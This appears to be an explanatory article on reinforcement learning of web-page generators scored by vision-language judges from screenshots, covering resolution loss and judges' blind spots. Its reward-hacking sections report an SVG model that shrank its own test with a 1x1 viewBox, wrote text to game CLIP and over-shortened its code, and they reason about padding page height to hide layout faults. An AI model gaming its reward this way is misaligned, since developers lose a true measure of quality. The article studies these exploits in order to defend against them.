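# Layout exploits in web page generators trained against vision-language judges

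## How a screenshot becomes a training reward

Large language models can write complete web pages, using HTML for the content, CSS for its appearance and position, and JavaScript for its behaviour. A browser then lays out and draws the page, and the result can be flawed even when the code contains no errors. For example, text may run out of its box, or a menu may cover the heading below it. To reduce such faults, developers increasingly train the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For web pages, the scorer is often a vision-language model, which accepts images along with text, and it scores a screenshot of the page. A layout exploit is a way of building pages that raises this score while the layout stays flawed or gets worse.

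The language model being trained is the generator, also called the policy in the technical literature. It receives a prompt, such as a request for a gym's booking page, and writes several versions of the page. A browser without a visible window runs each version, and a script saves one or more screenshots. The judge, a vision-language model, receives the screenshots with the original prompt and returns a score. This score is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The training algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the generator's internal weights to make the better-scoring versions more probable. In the simplest form of the loop, the generator never receives the screenshots, so it learns about appearance only through the score.

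### Why code checks and target images fall short

Reinforcement learning for ordinary code usually relies on unit tests, which run a program and check its answers, or on linters, which scan source code for errors and bad style. Both work on text and can't detect where a button appears on the screen. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write apps in React, a common JavaScript framework, and rewarded it only for satisfying a compiler and a linter. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but many of them rendered as a blank page. In one, a "Crop Rotation Planner", the generator wrote a heading and two labelled input fields, followed by meaningless repeated words. Adding a language model that read the source code and rated it against the request stopped the generator from producing such apps. A screenshot judge further improved spacing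 and legibility, though they found that training could work without it.

Comparing the screenshot with a picture of the correct page works only if a correct page exists. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the result with a reference image when the task is to reproduce a given design, and uses a vision-language judge for quality requirements that fixed rules cannot check. Most prompts have no reference image. *WebGen-V Bench* (2025) drops reference comparison because one instruction allows many valid designs, and *RefCraft* (2026) takes a similar position even for prompts that include existing websites as inspiration.

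Where a reference is available, similarity to it can also be a poor guide to quality, though the evidence comes from infographics, not web pages. *IGenBench* (2026) compared generated infographics with human-made originals. It found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between SSIM, a standard measure of pixel-level similarity, and the share of checking questions an infographic passed. Two image generators tied on a looser similarity measure but differed by more than 55 percentage points in the share of questions passed.

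### A worked example: ReLook

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project from Tencent, Peking University and others, describes the loop step by step. The team trained two small generators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,000 front-end tasks. Each page runs in an isolated copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, with no network access and with local stand-ins for fonts and images. A script takes three full-page screenshots: after loading, one second later and two seconds later. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the prompt, the code and all three images in a single call and returns one score. The later images can catch an animation that goes wrong or content that arrives late, but none of the three shows the contents of a menu that opens only on a click.

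The reward multiplies the judge's score by a length factor:

$$R = R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{judge}}$ is the visual score if every required screenshot is valid, and zero if any of them fails. $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for outputs under 12,000 tokens (word fragments), then falls linearly to zero at 14,000, so an output of 13,000 tokens keeps half its visual score. The length factor discourages repetition. Giving zero for a failed screenshot prevents the generator from being rewarded for code that looks plausible as text but produces no page, which is a real danger when the judge also receives the code. This rule, together with a prompt instruction to write code that a browser can display, raised the share of valid renders from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end.

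Later systems have kept this kind of gate. *WebVibe* (2026) gives zero to any page that fails to render and otherwise averages a functional score with a visual one. *WebGen-R1* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score screenshots from 0 to 5, and it also penalises structural failures before it rewards looks. Such a gate ensures that there is a rendered page to score, but not that its columns line up.

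ReLook adds a revision step, in which the generator can request written comments from the judge and rewrite the page within the same attempt. Some rewrites scored worse than the page they replaced, so Li and colleagues first tried penalizing drops in score. The generator then requested comments less often, which avoided the penalty but defeated the purpose of the step. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if its score beats the best so far, and the generator gets up to ten tries at each round. This rule stops scores from falling, but the judge does not score an accepted page a second time, so a revision it overrates by chance is accepted as readily as a real improvement.

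For evaluation Li and colleagues used a held-out judge, meaning one whose scores never served as the training reward. It was Gemini-2.5-Pro, scoring 300 tasks from a benchmark called ArtifactsBench on a scale of 0 to 100. They added the parts of the method one at a time to the Qwen generator:

| Training set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 21.59 |
| Judge's score as reward | 24.89 |
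| Plus zero reward for invalid renders | 25.84 |
| Plus the acceptance rule for revisions | 27.88 |

The judge's score accounts for the largest single gain. The same step produced a much smaller gain on the Llama generator, from 21.04 to 21.67, and the full method reached 23.08. Unit test results on a separate set of HTML tasks were mixed. With the judge's score as reward but no revision step, the Qwen generator's pass rate fell from 65.00% to 63.25%, while the Llama generator's rose from 57.50% to 61.75%. Five annotators also ran pages from the trained and untrained Qwen generators on 100 tasks without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the trained generator on 50 tasks, rated the two equal on 30 and preferred the untrained one on 20.

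These results support the claim that the training made pages better overall, but they are weaker evidence about layout. The evaluator also gives zero to a page with no valid screenshot, so part of the gain may come from more pages rendering. A second vision-language model can share the training judge's weaknesses, so the 100 human comparisons are the most independent check, but they did not assess layout separately.

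### What the judge is asked

Yang and colleagues print their judge's instructions in full, whereas published descriptions often reduce such instructions to a phrase such as "visual quality". During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the user's prompt and a single screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels, without the source code. It rates the app on whether it accomplishes the task, on aesthetic quality, and on "Good layout, color scheme, typography, and overall user experience". It returns one whole number from 0 to 10 with a short justification, and the software divides the number by ten before adding it to the other parts of the reward. Because layout has no separate score, a page with attractive colours and two overlapping labels can get the same score as a tidy but dull page, and the training algorithm can't distinguish them by that score.

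In a variant of this prompt, Yang and colleagues also asked the judge to name up to three lines of code responsible for the visual problems. The judge now received the code in the same call, so they instructed it to ignore the code until it had settled on a score, but they suspected that the code affected the score anyway. With this signal at full weight, the compile rate ended 0.236 below its peak. When they had the judge score the screenshot alone in one call and identify the lines at fault in a later one, the drop shrank to 0.020. Lowering the signal's weight also helped. They generally ran each configuration only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are not very reliable.

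Yang and colleagues used a different prompt to compare finished generators, and that prompt explicitly asks about spacing and alignment. Claude Opus 4.6 receives two screenshots, one from each generator, and must pick the better app, with no ties allowed. Judges of this kind can favour whichever image comes first, so the model judges each pair four times, with the first image alternating in the order A, B, B, A. The majority wins, and a two-two split counts as half a win for each side. A judge that always chose the first image would therefore tie every pair. Swapping the order does not correct for a fault that the judge overlooks in both positions, because all four rounds use the same two screenshots.

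### From scores to an update

Most of these systems turn scores into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that the AI company DeepSeek introduced. Its central idea is to grade on a curve. For each prompt the generator writes a group of pages, eight in both ReLook and BoT-GRPO, and the algorithm measures every page against the others in its group. If page $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

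$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation (how widely the rewards spread around the average), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that page more probable in future and a negative one makes them less probable. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the generator.

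Suppose a group of four pages scores 0, 6, 6 and 8, where the 0 is for a page that failed to render. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are about −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. If the page that scored 8 has a button covering a line of text and the judge did not detect it, that page still gets the highest advantage in the group. Basic GRPO gives every token of a page the same advantage, so the update reinforces the code that misplaced the button as much as the code that earned the score.

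Because only comparisons within the group count, a fault that all the pages share doesn't affect the advantages. If a judge takes two points off each page for the same crowded header, the average also falls by two and every advantage stays the same. The generator can learn to avoid a fault only when some pages in the group lack it and the judge scores those pages higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older algorithms because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group. Dividing by the spread also enlarges small differences when a group's scores lie close together.

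### Reward hacking and blind spots

Reward hacking means raising the reward without the improvement that the reward was supposed to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the problem as a gap between the true quality of an output, $r^{\star}$, and the proxy reward that training uses in its place, $\tilde{r}$:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

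Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the output. Under their stricter definition, training must shift the generator towards outputs that score high on the proxy while true quality falls. The broader definition only requires that the score rises and the page doesn't improve.

Neither version requires the generator to intend anything. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives the effect from an economic model in which a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several kinds of quality. Let $w_i$ be how much the developer cares about quality $i$, and let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. A quality that the evaluation does not cover has a weight of only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, while covered qualities get an added term from the reward, so effort moves to them. The system need only behave as if it were maximising a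 sum weighted this way. For web pages, the argument predicts the direction of the shift but not its size. It also assumes that the qualities compete for the same effort, and a layout that adapts to phones may need very little extra code.

A flaw in a page generated after training does not by itself prove reward hacking, since the generator may have produced the same flaw before training. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing such failures from symptoms alone. Convincing evidence of a layout exploit would show the judge's score rising during training while a separate measure of layout quality does not improve.

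A blind spot is a kind of fault that a judge reliably fails to penalise. Some blind spots are failures of perception, as when an overlapping button is visible in the screenshot but the judge still gives the page a high score. Others are failures of coverage, where the fault never appears in the image. The two judges in *CogEvol* (2026), a system for generating teaching materials, receive a desktop screenshot, so neither can penalise a page for breaking on a phone. Showing the same image to a careful person helps tell the two kinds apart. If the person can find the fault, a better judge might find it too. If not, improving the judge won't help, and the training loop needs other images or a measurement taken from the page itself. The distinction is less clear when the image is shrunk before it reaches the judge, because a fault that was obvious in the browser may no longer be visible.

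Some newer training loops cover more of the page by operating it. *CogEvol* takes 30% of its reward for interactive pages from a script that works the controls in a real browser and records the result. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its judge screenshots from before and after each action. A dropdown that opens behind a picture can then appear in the evidence, but only if one of the actions opens it.

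## What is lost between the browser and the judge

The judge scores an image of the page, and a fault in the page can disappear at any of several steps before scoring. A script first sets the viewport, the width and height of the area in which the browser lays out the page. It then captures either the first screen or the whole page. If the image exceeds the judge's size limit, software shrinks it. Finally, the judge divides the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a visual token, the unit in which it processes images.

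### Capturing the page

The viewport determines whether the browser draws a desktop or a phone layout, and the type of capture determines how much of that layout the judge receives. A first-screen capture records only what is visible before scrolling. *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 490 real web pages, each more than three screens tall in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel window. About 31% of them were longer than ten screens, and some reached 30. On a ten-screen page, a first-screen capture leaves out nine-tenths of the layout. Zhao and colleagues chose these pages for their length, so pages generated from short training prompts may lose less.

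A full-page capture, as in ReLook, produces an image too tall for most judges to take at full size.

### Shrinking to the input limit

Suppose a page is 1,440 pixels wide and 6,000 tall, and the judge accepts at most 1,500 pixels on the longer side. The software multiplies both dimensions by 1,500/6,000, or 0.25, so the judge receives an image of 360 by 1,500 pixels, with a sixteenth of the original pixels. Body text 16 pixels high is now 4 pixels high, and a one-pixel border is a faint tint. A button that was 8 pixels out of line is now off by 2, which even a careful person would probably miss.

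The real limits vary a great deal. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, lists two for each model, one on the longer side of the image and one on its number of visual tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models accept 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens, while older ones accept 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The resizing rule itself appears in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. The software keeps the image's proportions and picks the largest width $w$ and height $h$ that satisfy

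$$\max(w,h) \le E \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil \le T$$

where $E$ is the limit on the longer side, $T$ is the token limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 28 is there because each patch is 28 pixels square. For an ordinary screenshot the token limit usually decides the final size, but for a tall page the limit on the longer side does. The 6,000-pixel page shrinks to 618 by 2,576 pixels on a recent Claude model and takes up only 2,116 of the 4,784 tokens, so more than half of the judge's capacity for detail goes unused.

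OpenAI uses patches of 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. The level called "high" is not the highest; "original" is. The table applies the published rules of both companies to the same page of 1,440 by 6,000 pixels, with all sizes in pixels:

| Judge and setting | Scale | 16-pixel text becomes | 8-pixel misalignment becomes | Side of the page area in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
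| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 1.00 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 0.53 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 60 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 0.43 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 94 |
| Older Claude models | 0.26 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 107 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 0.09 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 375 |

The last column gives the width of the square of the original page that each of the judge's tokens represents. A 32-pixel square holds a word or part of a button, while a 107-pixel square can hold several lines of text and the gaps between them. Each token has to represent more of the page as the image shrinks, although patches do not erase what is inside them.

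Defaults also differ between models from the same company. If a developer omits the detail setting, GPT-6 Astra keeps this page at full size, but GPT-5.4 shrinks it to 0.34. Switching judges can therefore change what the reward measures even if the rest of the training code stays the same.

According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 have a default budget of about 1,120 tokens per image, with about 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. If 1,120 tokens are spread evenly, each covers a square about 34 pixels wide on a first screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, and about 88 pixels wide on the full 6,000-pixel page. At the highest setting, each token on the full page covers a square about 62 pixels wide. ReLook's judge, Qwen2.5-VL, has an image encoder that adapts to different resolutions, so it has no single scale factor to compare with these.

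Anthropic's interface rejects any image with a side longer than 8,000 pixels, and OpenAI's rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. At original detail, a page 1,440 pixels wide reaches OpenAI's limit at a height of about 21,300 pixels. Below these limits, both normally shrink large images without warning. Anthropic offers a setting that returns an error instead of shrinking the image, which lets a training team find out that its judge has been receiving reduced pages.

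### First screen, full page or tiles

A script can avoid the choice between coverage and detail by cutting the full-page capture into tiles the size of one screen. For the 6,000-pixel page and a recent Claude judge, the three options compare as follows:

| Capture | Share of page | Scale | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen, 1,440 by 900 | 15% | 1.00 | 1,716 |
| Full page in one image | 100% | 0.43 | 2,116 |
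| Seven tiles | 100% | 1.00 | 11,440 |

Sending a page as tiles costs more than five times as much as sending it as a single shrunken image. At Anthropic's list price of $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, one pass over a training set the size of ReLook's, with 3,000 tasks and eight pages for each, would cost about $1,100 in image input with tiles and about $200 with single shrunken images.

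Tiles also make some faults harder to detect. A card that crosses a tile boundary appears as two fragments, and the judge must compare separate images to detect a change in the left margin halfway down the page. Zhao and colleagues tested both formats on a related task, in which models received a screenshot of a long page and wrote code to reproduce it. Gemini 3 Pro's average score rose from 6.77 out of 10 with one tall image to 7.22 with tiles, while GPT-5.2's fell from 6.50 to 6.14. GPT-5.2's marks for visual styling improved from 6.00 to 6.45, but its marks for matching the page's length dropped from 7.02 to 5.33. A smaller model, GLM-4.1V-9B, treated the tiles as separate pages of a website, and its average score fell from 4.87 to 0.94.

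Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to gain the most, rising from 3.81 with full-page screenshots to 6.74 with tiles, but little of that gain came from sharper images. Its interface had accepted only 56% of the full-page screenshots, probably because of the 8,000-pixel limit, which a page in this collection reaches at about seven and a half screens. Zhao and colleagues gave every refused page a zero, so the accepted pages averaged about 6.8 (3.81 divided by 0.56). That is close to the score with tiles, although the accepted pages were presumably the shorter and easier ones. A training loop that also gave refused pages a zero would penalize a generator for tall pages, whatever their quality.

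### How perception changes with resolution

Shrinking the screenshot affects the reward only if the judge would have used the lost detail. The available experiments mostly test reading text and locating elements, and do not measure how many layout faults a judge finds at different image sizes.

The simplest comparison comes from *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a blog post by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. Five OpenAI and Google models answered 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of exam questions presented as images, at low detail and at the automatic setting. All five did better at the automatic setting. GPT-4.1 rose from 40.1% to 57.5% and GPT-5.5 from 65.2% to 79.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 75.5% to 78.4%. With the smaller, low-detail images, GPT-5.5 produced more reasoning text and cost 5.1 cents per question instead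 of 4.5.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, rendered exam questions as images in fonts from 9 to 64 points and gave them to two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Both were least accurate at 9 points and generally did best between 32 and 48. Even at 16 points, which is clearly legible, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 76.0% when it received the same questions as ordinary text. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* similarly warns that in documents, small fields such as email addresses tend to degrade first when an image shrinks.

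Coarse structure survives better than fine detail. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) gave models screenshots of software and instructions such as clicking the element to the right of a named button. Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 22.0% of its clicks correctly. When they blurred the screenshots heavily enough to make small text unreadable, it still placed 16.7% correctly, compared with 6.5% on a blank image. They infer that the model relies more on the overall arrangement than on fine text, though blur alone can't separate a failure to read from a failure to locate. If judges work the same way, a judge could still form a stable impression of a shrunken page and give it a normal score when its small faults are no longer visible.

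*LongWebBench* also offers indirect evidence on whether shrinking images affects judging. Its judge, GPT-4o, compares a full-page image of each generated page with the original. Under OpenAI's rules for that model, a page ten screens tall is shrunk to about 0.19 of its original height and width, which makes 16-pixel text 3 pixels high. On 100 sampled pages, the automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for page length, 0.77 for overall layout and 0.60 for visual style, which includes fonts and spacing. That order is consistent with shrinking having removed fine detail. However, Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on style to differences in taste and to the limits of judging design from a screenshot, and they did not test different image sizes.

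### A model that shrank its own test

The clearest known exploit of resolution comes from vector graphics, not web pages. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to write SVG, a format that describes a picture as code for shapes and text. In their main task, the model receives a picture and writes SVG code that should reproduce it. Software renders the code, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the original picture. One part of that reward is

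$$R_{\text{img}} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert I_{\text{in}} - I_{\text{pred}} \right\rVert_2^2,\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

Here $I_{\text{in}}$ is the original picture, $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the rendered drawing and $N$ is the number of pixels. The code first adjusts both images to the same average brightness and contrast, and the clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Other parts of the reward compare edges and general visual similarity. This task used no vision-language judge.

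An SVG file can declare a viewBox, the rectangle of drawing coordinates that the picture shows. The training code used the generated file's viewBox to set the size of the rendered image, and the model learned to declare a viewBox of 1 by 1. The renderer produced a tiny image, and the code shrank the original picture to match it. Both pictures lost most of their information, including most of the differences between them, so the reward rose although the drawings had not improved.

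Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by rendering every drawing at the size and proportions of the original picture, so the model could no longer control the resolution. They do not report how far the reward rose or how often the model used the trick. The case therefore shows that a model can learn such an exploit during training, but not how often this will happen.

They describe two more hacks. To encourage compact code, they had added a reward for length:

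$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the length of the generated code and $L_{\text{gt}}$ the length of the reference code. A drawing as long as the reference gets 0.75, and one half as long gets the full 1. Below half, the formula stays at 1, so nothing in it pushes the length back up. In some cases the code kept getting shorter until the output became unusable. They tried a fixed penalty of −1 for anything under half the reference length, but found it more stable to give the length reward a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually.

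The other hack appeared when the generator drew from a written description. Part of the reward came from CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The generator learned to raise this score by writing the description inside the picture instead of drawing anything. Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements before rendering and adding a larger model's evaluation to the reward. Deleting text would not work for web pages, because they need it.

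### Could a web page generator do the same?

With full-page captures, a web page generator also has some control over resolution, because its code sets the page's height. On a recent Claude judge, a page 3,000 pixels tall shrinks to 0.86 of its size, and 16-pixel text stays almost 14 pixels high. If the generator adds another 3,000 pixels of content or empty space, the scale halves, so the same text is under 7 pixels high and every overlap and misalignment in the original half is half as large. If the judge then overlooks those faults and scores the taller page above others in its group, GRPO will reinforce the extra height.

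That a web page generator would learn this is still an inference from the SVG case and the published resizing rules. Some features of the training loops would work against it. A judge may mark down a page with a long empty stretch, and Anthropic's 8,000-pixel limit stops the shrinking at a scale of about 0.32. ReLook reduces the reward for very long code, but this is weak protection because a single CSS rule can add thousands of pixels of height. BoT-GRPO avoids the problem because its screenshots are always 1,280 by 800 pixels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts without shrinking under the current rules. However, the judge then receives nothing from further down the page. Fixed-size tiles would also keep the scale constant, and would cover the whole page.

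## Which layout faults judges miss and which they imagine

Even with a sharp image of the whole page, a judge can miss a fault or report one that isn't there. To measure both errors, researchers need pages whose faults they know exactly. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) builds such a test from phone screens, most of them written in HTML like web pages. A program takes a clean page and changes one thing in its code, such as the letter spacing of a label. It then reads the changed element's position and size from the DOM, the browser's tree of page elements. The resulting bounding box is the correct answer. The judge receives only the screenshot, with no reference design, and must draw a box around every fault.

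### Faults planted in page code

The main test has 2,765 screenshots. 607 are clean (120 real screens and 487 generated ones), and the rest each contain one planted fault. Of the planted faults, 920 are general, meaning they would be wrong in any design, such as missing images, overlapping elements or text that runs off the screen. The other 1,238 are local style faults, where one element doesn't match the rest of its page, such as a square-cornered button among round ones. The screenshots measure 720 by 1,600 pixels. Recent Claude models accept that size without shrinking it, so lost resolution can't explain their misses.

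A judge's box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

where $A$ is the judge's box and $B$ the true one. The threshold is 0.5. If the faulty label is 100 by 40 pixels and the judge draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, the IoU is 0.51 and the box only just counts.

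Recall is the share of real faults that a judge finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that mark a real fault. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A false alarm is any fault reported on a clean page. The five commercial judges all received the same prompt:

| Judge | General faults found | Local style faults found | Precision | F1 | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged |
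|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 | 18% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 | 62% | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 | 50% | 45% |

No judge found even half of the general faults. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, but it also reported faults on most of the clean screens. The nine open models that Sun and colleagues tested without further training reached an F1 of at most 0.15, while ProofJudge, a small model they trained for this task, reached 0.48. Four of the nine open models flagged nearly every clean page. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model made for operating software, flagged only 8% of clean real screens and no clean generated ones, but it found almost no faults.

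Imprecise boxes explain only a small part of the misses. When Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3, Gemini 4 Argon's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.43, and the ranking of the judges hardly changed. The figures for general faults are a limited measure of how well judges detect layout faults, since only 115 of the 920 faults are overlaps and 47 are overflowing text, while 347 are display faults such as a cropped image or a "null" where a value should be.

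Some of the local style faults would be hard for anyone to spot. The typical colour fault changes a thin accent that covers 2.6% of the pixels in its box. Of 62 icon faults that the team examined more closely, 43 look normal on their page and break only the conventions of a particular phone brand. Claude Opus 5.5 found three of those 43, and the other four commercial judges found none.

### Broken words and touching letters

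A second test covers text layout alone, with 367 faults on pages in English. The table gives the share of each kind that three judges found:

| Fault | Number | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 50 | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Needless ellipsis | 72 | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Lines of a paragraph touch | 20 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Letters spaced wider than in similar labels | 46 | 41% | 59% | 80% |
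| Short label wraps onto a second line | 23 | 43% | 26% | 43% |
| Lines spaced wider than in similar paragraphs | 17 | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| Lone word or character on the last line | 73 | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| Letters touch | 66 | 17% | 27% | 73% |
| All faults | 367 | 47% | 54% | 72% |

The two faults that judges catch most easily change the text. A broken word leaves two fragments, and an ellipsis adds a mark and removes some letters, so a model that reads the text can catch both. Touching letters and a lone last word leave the wording unchanged. This explanation fits the pattern for Gemini 4 Argon and gpt-6.1-sol, but Sun and colleagues do not test it.

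Gemini 4 Argon and gpt-6.1-sol missed nearly all small spacing errors. The weaker version of the touching-letters fault reduces the spacing by 0.08 of the font size, which is 1.3 pixels in 16-pixel text. Gemini 4 Argon found 3% of these and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%. When the letters in one label were about 1 pixel further apart than those in neighbouring labels, they found 0% and 8%. The study did not compare the judges with designers, so it's unclear how many of these errors a person would catch.

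Claude Opus 5.5 looks much better on this test, but it drew boxes on 80% of the 75 clean pages. The test also includes 71 hard negatives, in which the program gave every similar label or paragraph the same unusual spacing so that none stands out. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 96% of those, gpt-6.1-sol 68% and Gemini 4 Argon 56%. A designer might reasonably dislike very wide spacing even when consistent, so these flags are false alarms only under the benchmark's rule that a consistent page is correct.

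### How far the labels can be trusted

Some apparent false alarms are correct reports on pages with wrong labels. One member of the team checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled. Some pages labelled clean had a fault, and on other pages the planted change was hidden or looked fine. Leaving out these 85 items changed every F1 score by at most 0.01 and did not change the judges' ranking. However, this corrects only the items in the sample. If the rest of the test has a similar error rate, about 18%, several hundred wrong labels remain.

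In another check, three AI judges looked for faults on 75 generated pages labeled clean. On 13 of the pages, two of the judges independently drew a box around the same place, for example a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. With those 13 pages excluded, Gemini 4 Argon still flagged 16% of the clean generated pages and gpt-6.1-sol flagged 39%. The check is not fully independent, because Gemini 4 Argon was one of the three judges. Still, it suggests that most of gpt-6.1-sol's false alarms are mistakes by the judge, while Gemini 4 Argon's true false-alarm rate could be somewhat lower than the rate in the table.

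### Seeing a change without calling it a fault

When a judge misses a fault, it may not have perceived it, or it may have perceived it but not treated it as wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested perception separately in *DiffSpot*. They rebuilt real web pages as self-contained HTML, changed one CSS property of one element, and took screenshots before and after at 1,280 by 800 pixels. They kept a pair only if every pixel outside the changed element stayed the same. The benchmark has 3,900 such pairs, covering 13 CSS properties at three levels of difficulty, plus 500 pairs of identical images. The models had to describe any difference in their own words.

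Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models, correctly named 40.7% of the changes. On the hardest third, no model reached 23%. The kind of change mattered a great deal:

- Changes to the way a row distributes its content, which move whole rows of text, were the easiest. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 87.0% of them.
- Claude Opus 4.7 named 70.3% of changes to the text itself.
- For rounded corners, the median model named 13.3%.
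- For line height, the median was only 4.0%.

The number of changed pixels did not predict which properties the models detected. Line height matters for layout because crowded lines make a paragraph hard to read. The judges in ScreenProof did better on lines that touch, detecting 60% to 70% of them, but touching lines are a more extreme fault than most of the line-height changes here.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a difference in only 0.4% of the identical pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.6%, which is very different from the result on ScreenProof's clean pages. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that strong models rarely invent differences when they have two images to compare. Many of their false alarms on single screenshots may come from deciding what counts as a fault without a reference image.

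*DiffSpot* leaves out changes that shift other elements, because Zhang and colleagues wanted each pair to test one property, but real layout faults often arise from such changes. The models they tested are also older than the best judges in ScreenProof, so *DiffSpot*'s absolute scores may be out of date.

### Recognizing a fault and locating it

Models often do much better when shown where to look. In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues drew a red box on a screenshot and asked the model to name the defect inside it. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 59 of 70 items (84%). On the unmarked screens of the main test, it found only 38% of general faults, though the two tests did not use the same items.

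Jahin and Parvez found a similar gap in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, their clicking test on software screenshots. Its 994 instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot but name different relations, such as "nearest" and "farthest", so each instruction has a different correct element. The strongest of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the right element 31% of the time. Every model scored below 50% on alignment and on proximity.

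Most of these errors came from clicking on neither of the two candidate elements, rather than from confusing "nearest" with "farthest". Depending on the relation, between 60% and 92% of all clicks missed both. When a click in a proximity task did land on one of them, it was the right one about nine times in ten. With numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's accuracy across all relations rose from 30% to 87%. Since the marks remove most of the search from the task, the gain shows how much accuracy GPT-5 lost by having to locate the elements. A judge could not use such marks on an unknown fault.

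The pattern differed for occlusion, where one element partly covers another. Among clicks that landed on one of the two candidates, only about 55% were on the right one, close to chance. This could matter for judges because overlap is a common layout fault, but the occlusion tasks used only artificial screens. For alignment, the corresponding figure changed with the rule for classifying clicks, and Jahin and Parvez draw no conclusion from it. Their alignment task also tests only whether a model can tell that two elements share a row or column, not whether it would notice a button 8 pixels out of line.

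*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that explore working Android apps on their own and report any defects they encounter. The benchmark contains 508 known defects in 61 apps, including layout defects such as overlapping or misaligned elements. It scores reaching the screen where a defect appears separately from reporting the defect, which distinguishes defects the agent never reached from those it reached but failed to recognize. GPT-6 Astra reached 90% of the layout defects and reported 47%. The best system on layout, Claude Opus 5.5 running inside the coding tool Claude Code, reached 97% and reported 54%. Both therefore failed to report almost half of the layout defects they reached.

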